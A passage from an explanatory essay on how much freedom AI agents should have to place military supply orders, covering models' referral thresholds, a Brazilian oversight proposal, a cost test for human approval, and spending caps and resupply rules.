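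The models also differed in how readily they referred decisions to a person, and neither size nor model family predicted the difference. GPT-5 mini tended to act once its accuracy exceeded about 53 per cent, while the smaller GPT-5 nano tended to refer decisions until its accuracy reached 91 per cent. Replacing one with the other would greatly change an approver's workload, even if the written instructions stayed the same. Stronger models existed by late 2026, but an army would still have to measure how readily its chosen model refers decisions.

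DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju improved a small Qwen model's decisions about when to refer a choice to a person by training it to work out the expected loss from an error first. When they gave it the usual accuracy of that kind of prediction, it made almost no mistakes in these decisions. Without that figure, it generated its own, and its score fell to about 84 per cent. A supply command should therefore keep its own record of how often the agent is right about each type of order, and use that record instead of the agent's confidence.

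### The Brazilian proposal

Braga and colleagues, at the Aeronautics Institute of Technology, propose a more cautious arrangement for Brazil's navy, army and air force. A coordinating agent would divide each request among specialised agents, each with access to limited data and tools. A person would have to approve any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems before it took effect.

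The agents' freedom would depend on their work. In administration, they could query and combine logistics, financial and maintenance data fairly freely, but could only write reports and analyses. At the operational level, they could propose courses of action, which the commander would have to approve. They could compare the cost and risk of new equipment, but people would make the final decision on what to acquire. For a resupply trip, they could suggest routes and explain the dangers of each.

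For most supplies, limiting administrative agents to writing reports is stricter than requiring a person to approve their orders. An agent under this limit can't submit a requisition for washers even after a sergeant agrees, so the sergeant has to submit it. This is level 4 on the ten-level automation scale. A less strict reading might allow automatic orders for office paper, which affects no weapon, but the limit on administrative agents seems to rule that out. It is also unclear which supplies count as "operational". Even an alternator might, since a truck can't join an operation without one.

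The proposal is conceptual and untested. Braga and colleagues want to try a prototype in a simulated joint exercise and measure how often people override the agents and how long approval takes. Most of the military trials so far lack data on approval time. The override rate is less informative by itself, because approvers who reject 2 per cent of recommendations may be supervising an excellent agent or may have stopped reading. Planting errors in the recommendations would help distinguish careful approvers from inattentive ones.

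### Putting a price on approval

A rough cost comparison can show where approval is worthwhile. If an order has a chance p of being wrong, and a wrong order that goes through causes a loss L, the expected loss without approval is pL. An approver who catches a share r of the wrong orders reduces this to p(1 − r)L, so approval saves p·r·L per order.

Approval also has costs. Each review costs c. An hour's delay costs d, and the order waits h hours. The approver may refuse a share f of the good orders, each of which loses M. Good orders make up 1 − p of the total, so approval pays when

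p·r·L > c + d·h + (1 − p)·f·M

The table uses invented inputs to show how the test works. Both examples assume that approvers never refuse a good order (f = 0).

| | Cheap washers | Ammunition convoy, one-hour wait | Ammunition convoy, four-hour wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the order is wrong (p) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Share of errors caught (r) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss from a wrong order (L) | $600 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
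| Cost of review (c) | $40 | $100 | $100 |
| Cost of an hour's delay (d) | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| What approval saves | $3 | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| What approval costs | $40 | $5,100 | $20,100 |
| Does approval pay? | No | Yes | No |

Requiring approval for the washers would cost far more than it saved. At the same error rate, a wrong order would have to cost more than $8,000 before a $40 review paid for itself. A two-minute check would cost DLA $2.35 and would pay for itself if the reviewer caught at least 40 per cent of wrong orders. But software could check for duplicates and odd quantities at almost no cost, and a reviewer would then catch a much smaller share of the remaining wrong orders.

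For the convoy, the break-even wait is just under two and a half hours. A commander could decide whether to require approval at all by comparing that figure with how long an answer normally takes. It would be a mistake to use it as a cutoff once a request has been sent, because the time already spent waiting is lost either way. If three hours have passed and an answer is likely within ten minutes, it makes sense to wait for it.

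Setting f to 0 overstates the value of approval. If the approver refuses 2 per cent of good convoys and the wait is one hour, approval costs more than it saves when each wrongful refusal costs more than about $390,000. An artillery battery that runs out of shells could easily lose more than that.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's threshold is the same test if we assume a perfect reviewer, no delay and no wrongful refusals. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) studies a junior AI agent that can pass work to a senior one, and also accounts for how reliable the senior is. The junior should hand over work more readily if the senior is reliable, errors are serious and handing over takes little effort. A military rule also needs to include the harm from delay, because for the convoy that harm is many times greater than the burden of review.

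### What the sum leaves out

The test counts only money, so the $500,000 might cover a convoy's trucks and cargo but not its drivers. A planner could add a dollar value for each life, but would have to count both the drivers who might die on the road and the soldiers who might die waiting for ammunition. Even then, a commander who orders people down a dangerous road has to answer for that decision, whether or not the calculation favoured it.

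The test also doesn't account for legal authority. If US law requires a contracting officer to sign, the officer must sign even if review costs more than it saves. The test may help the Pentagon argue for a different rule, but it doesn't authorize an agent to act as if the rule had already changed.

A single fault can cause many bad orders at once. Suppose a faulty update makes the agents in 1,000 workshops each order twelve unneeded alternators on the same morning. Applied to one order at a time, the test would show only a modest loss from each, and each sergeant would see a normal order for twelve. Together, the orders would take 12,000 alternators, empty the depots and perhaps trigger new purchases. Preventing this requires monitoring the total across all units, which software can do more easily than 1,000 separate approvers.

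The result also depends on who supplies the numbers. A battalion that calculates L for its own surplus alternators may count the cost of storing them but leave out the harm to the other battalion, whose trucks needed them.

### Five kinds of order

The table gives a reasonable starting point for American forces, assuming that the software enforces its limits reliably.

| Order | What software could send alone | What a person should approve |
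|---|---|---|
| Routine parts | Usual items in usual quantities | Scarce parts and unusual quantities |
| Fuel | Normal refills that match the distance driven | Large increases and dangerous deliveries |
| Medical supplies | Ordinary dressings and medicines | The allocation of blood and anything else in short supply |
| Ammunition | A standard load that a commander has approved in advance | Other deliveries and all scarce missiles |
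| Major purchases | Price comparisons and drafts | The commitment to pay |

For routine parts, as for the washers, the money for prior approval would do more good if it paid staff to check a sample of orders afterwards and count the stock on a few shelves. An order for a cheap part can still need approval if only ten of that part exist, because an unnecessary order could leave someone else without a working vehicle.

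For fuel orders, the most important factor is what the approver can see. If the screen shows only the reading from the battalion's faulty meter, r is close to zero, and approval fails the test however expensive the mistake. An order should go to a person when recorded fuel use doesn't match the distance driven, and that person needs to be able to send someone to check the tank. A large increase in the amount ordered also deserves attention because it may reveal a coming operation. The officer who controls the road should approve the trip separately.

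With medical supplies, unlike most orders, the main worry is wrongly refusing an order. A surplus box of dressings costs little, but a wrongful refusal may lead to a death, so M is much larger than L. Supermarket staff often reduced orders soon after running out of stock, which was the worst time to do it. An army could guard against that by letting approvers question or increase a medical order, but not reduce it below a minimum set by a medical officer. Blood is different because it spoils, and a surplus at one hospital may mean a shortage at another. A medical officer should decide who gets it, though each hospital could have a standing right to a small emergency amount.

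Ammunition orders should usually need a person's approval, provided that somebody can answer quickly. If the commander sleeps for six hours, a deputy needs the authority to decide. In Phelps's story, an uncrewed vessel brings six canisters of missiles to a battery that has two interceptors left, and other batteries would presumably have wanted them too. Software may work out that the battery will run out by morning, but which battery should get the missiles depends on what the commander intends to defend.

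The case for approval is clearest for major purchases. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that DLA's $400,000 order for 1,000 alternators has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong. An error would waste $100,000, and a $500 review would catch half of such errors. The review would save $1,000 on average before its own cost, so it is worthwhile if the delay costs less than $500. When a part takes months or years to arrive, an extra day should rarely cost that much. A contracting officer has to sign for an order of this size anyway.

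### Setting the limits in advance

A spending cap is the simplest way to let an agent order by itself. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) includes a sample rule that refers any payment above a set threshold to a person. The rule is "hard", meaning the agent can't weigh it against other goals. A cap on each order isn't enough, because an agent with a $5,000 limit could send twenty orders of $4,800 in a day and spend $96,000. A second limit of $10,000 a day would stop it after two orders. Software has to add up the orders from all the unit's agents to apply the daily limit.

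Supply systems already enforce some limits automatically. Under the Defense Logistics Agency's rules, the system rejects many requisitions if the fund code, which identifies the funding source, is missing or invalid. A valid code doesn't show that the unit needs the goods, so an agent also needs limits on items and quantities. For example, fuel is cheap for its weight, so an order well within a spending cap could still require all of a battalion's trucks to carry it.

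The commander should be able to raise the cap quickly when fighting intensifies, but only for a fixed period. The cap should then return to its old level unless someone renews the increase. A permanent increase made in an emergency would leave the agent with too much freedom after the fighting eases.

Cancellation periods suit orders that can wait. The Defense Logistics Agency's *DLM 4000.25-1* (2017), a manual for the requisition system, already provides a document that units can use to cancel a request. A depot could hold routine orders for 24 hours before releasing the goods. A sergeant who read the notices once a day would see every order in time to cancel it, but only a quarter of them if the hold were six hours. Holding an order for washers costs almost nothing. For the ammunition convoy, a four-hour hold costs $20,000, as much as waiting four hours for approval.

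A commander needs to approve resupply in advance in case communications are lost. Suppose a company has 72 hours of water, batteries and ammunition, and a delivery takes 24 hours. Its commander could tell the depot to send one standard load if it hears nothing from the company for 36 hours. The load would arrive after 60 hours, 12 hours before supplies ran out. The commander's order would list the goods and quantities, and it would allow only one load before a person had to decide again.

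An enemy could exploit such a rule by jamming the radio and waiting on the road. Limiting the rule to a single load reduces what the enemy can gain. The officer who controls the route should also be free to change it or stop the trip. The commander could set different waiting times for different units, so that the enemy can't use the start of the jamming to predict when a delivery will come.

When contact returns, the company's agent may resend orders that the depot has already received. Under the Defense Logistics Agency's rules, each requisition has a unique document number. The depot can recognise and ignore a repeat if the agent reuses the original number, but may send everything twice if the agent creates a new one.

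Waller suggests starting with a pilot covering one important family of repair parts or one type of medical supply. The Army would record consumption where troops use the goods, authorize a central cell to replenish them, and set limits for units that lose contact. He would judge the pilot by shortages and emergency deliveries as well as stock levels. The Army could also randomly assign some units to require approval and others to use only the limits. The results would replace several of the invented numbers in the cost test with real ones.
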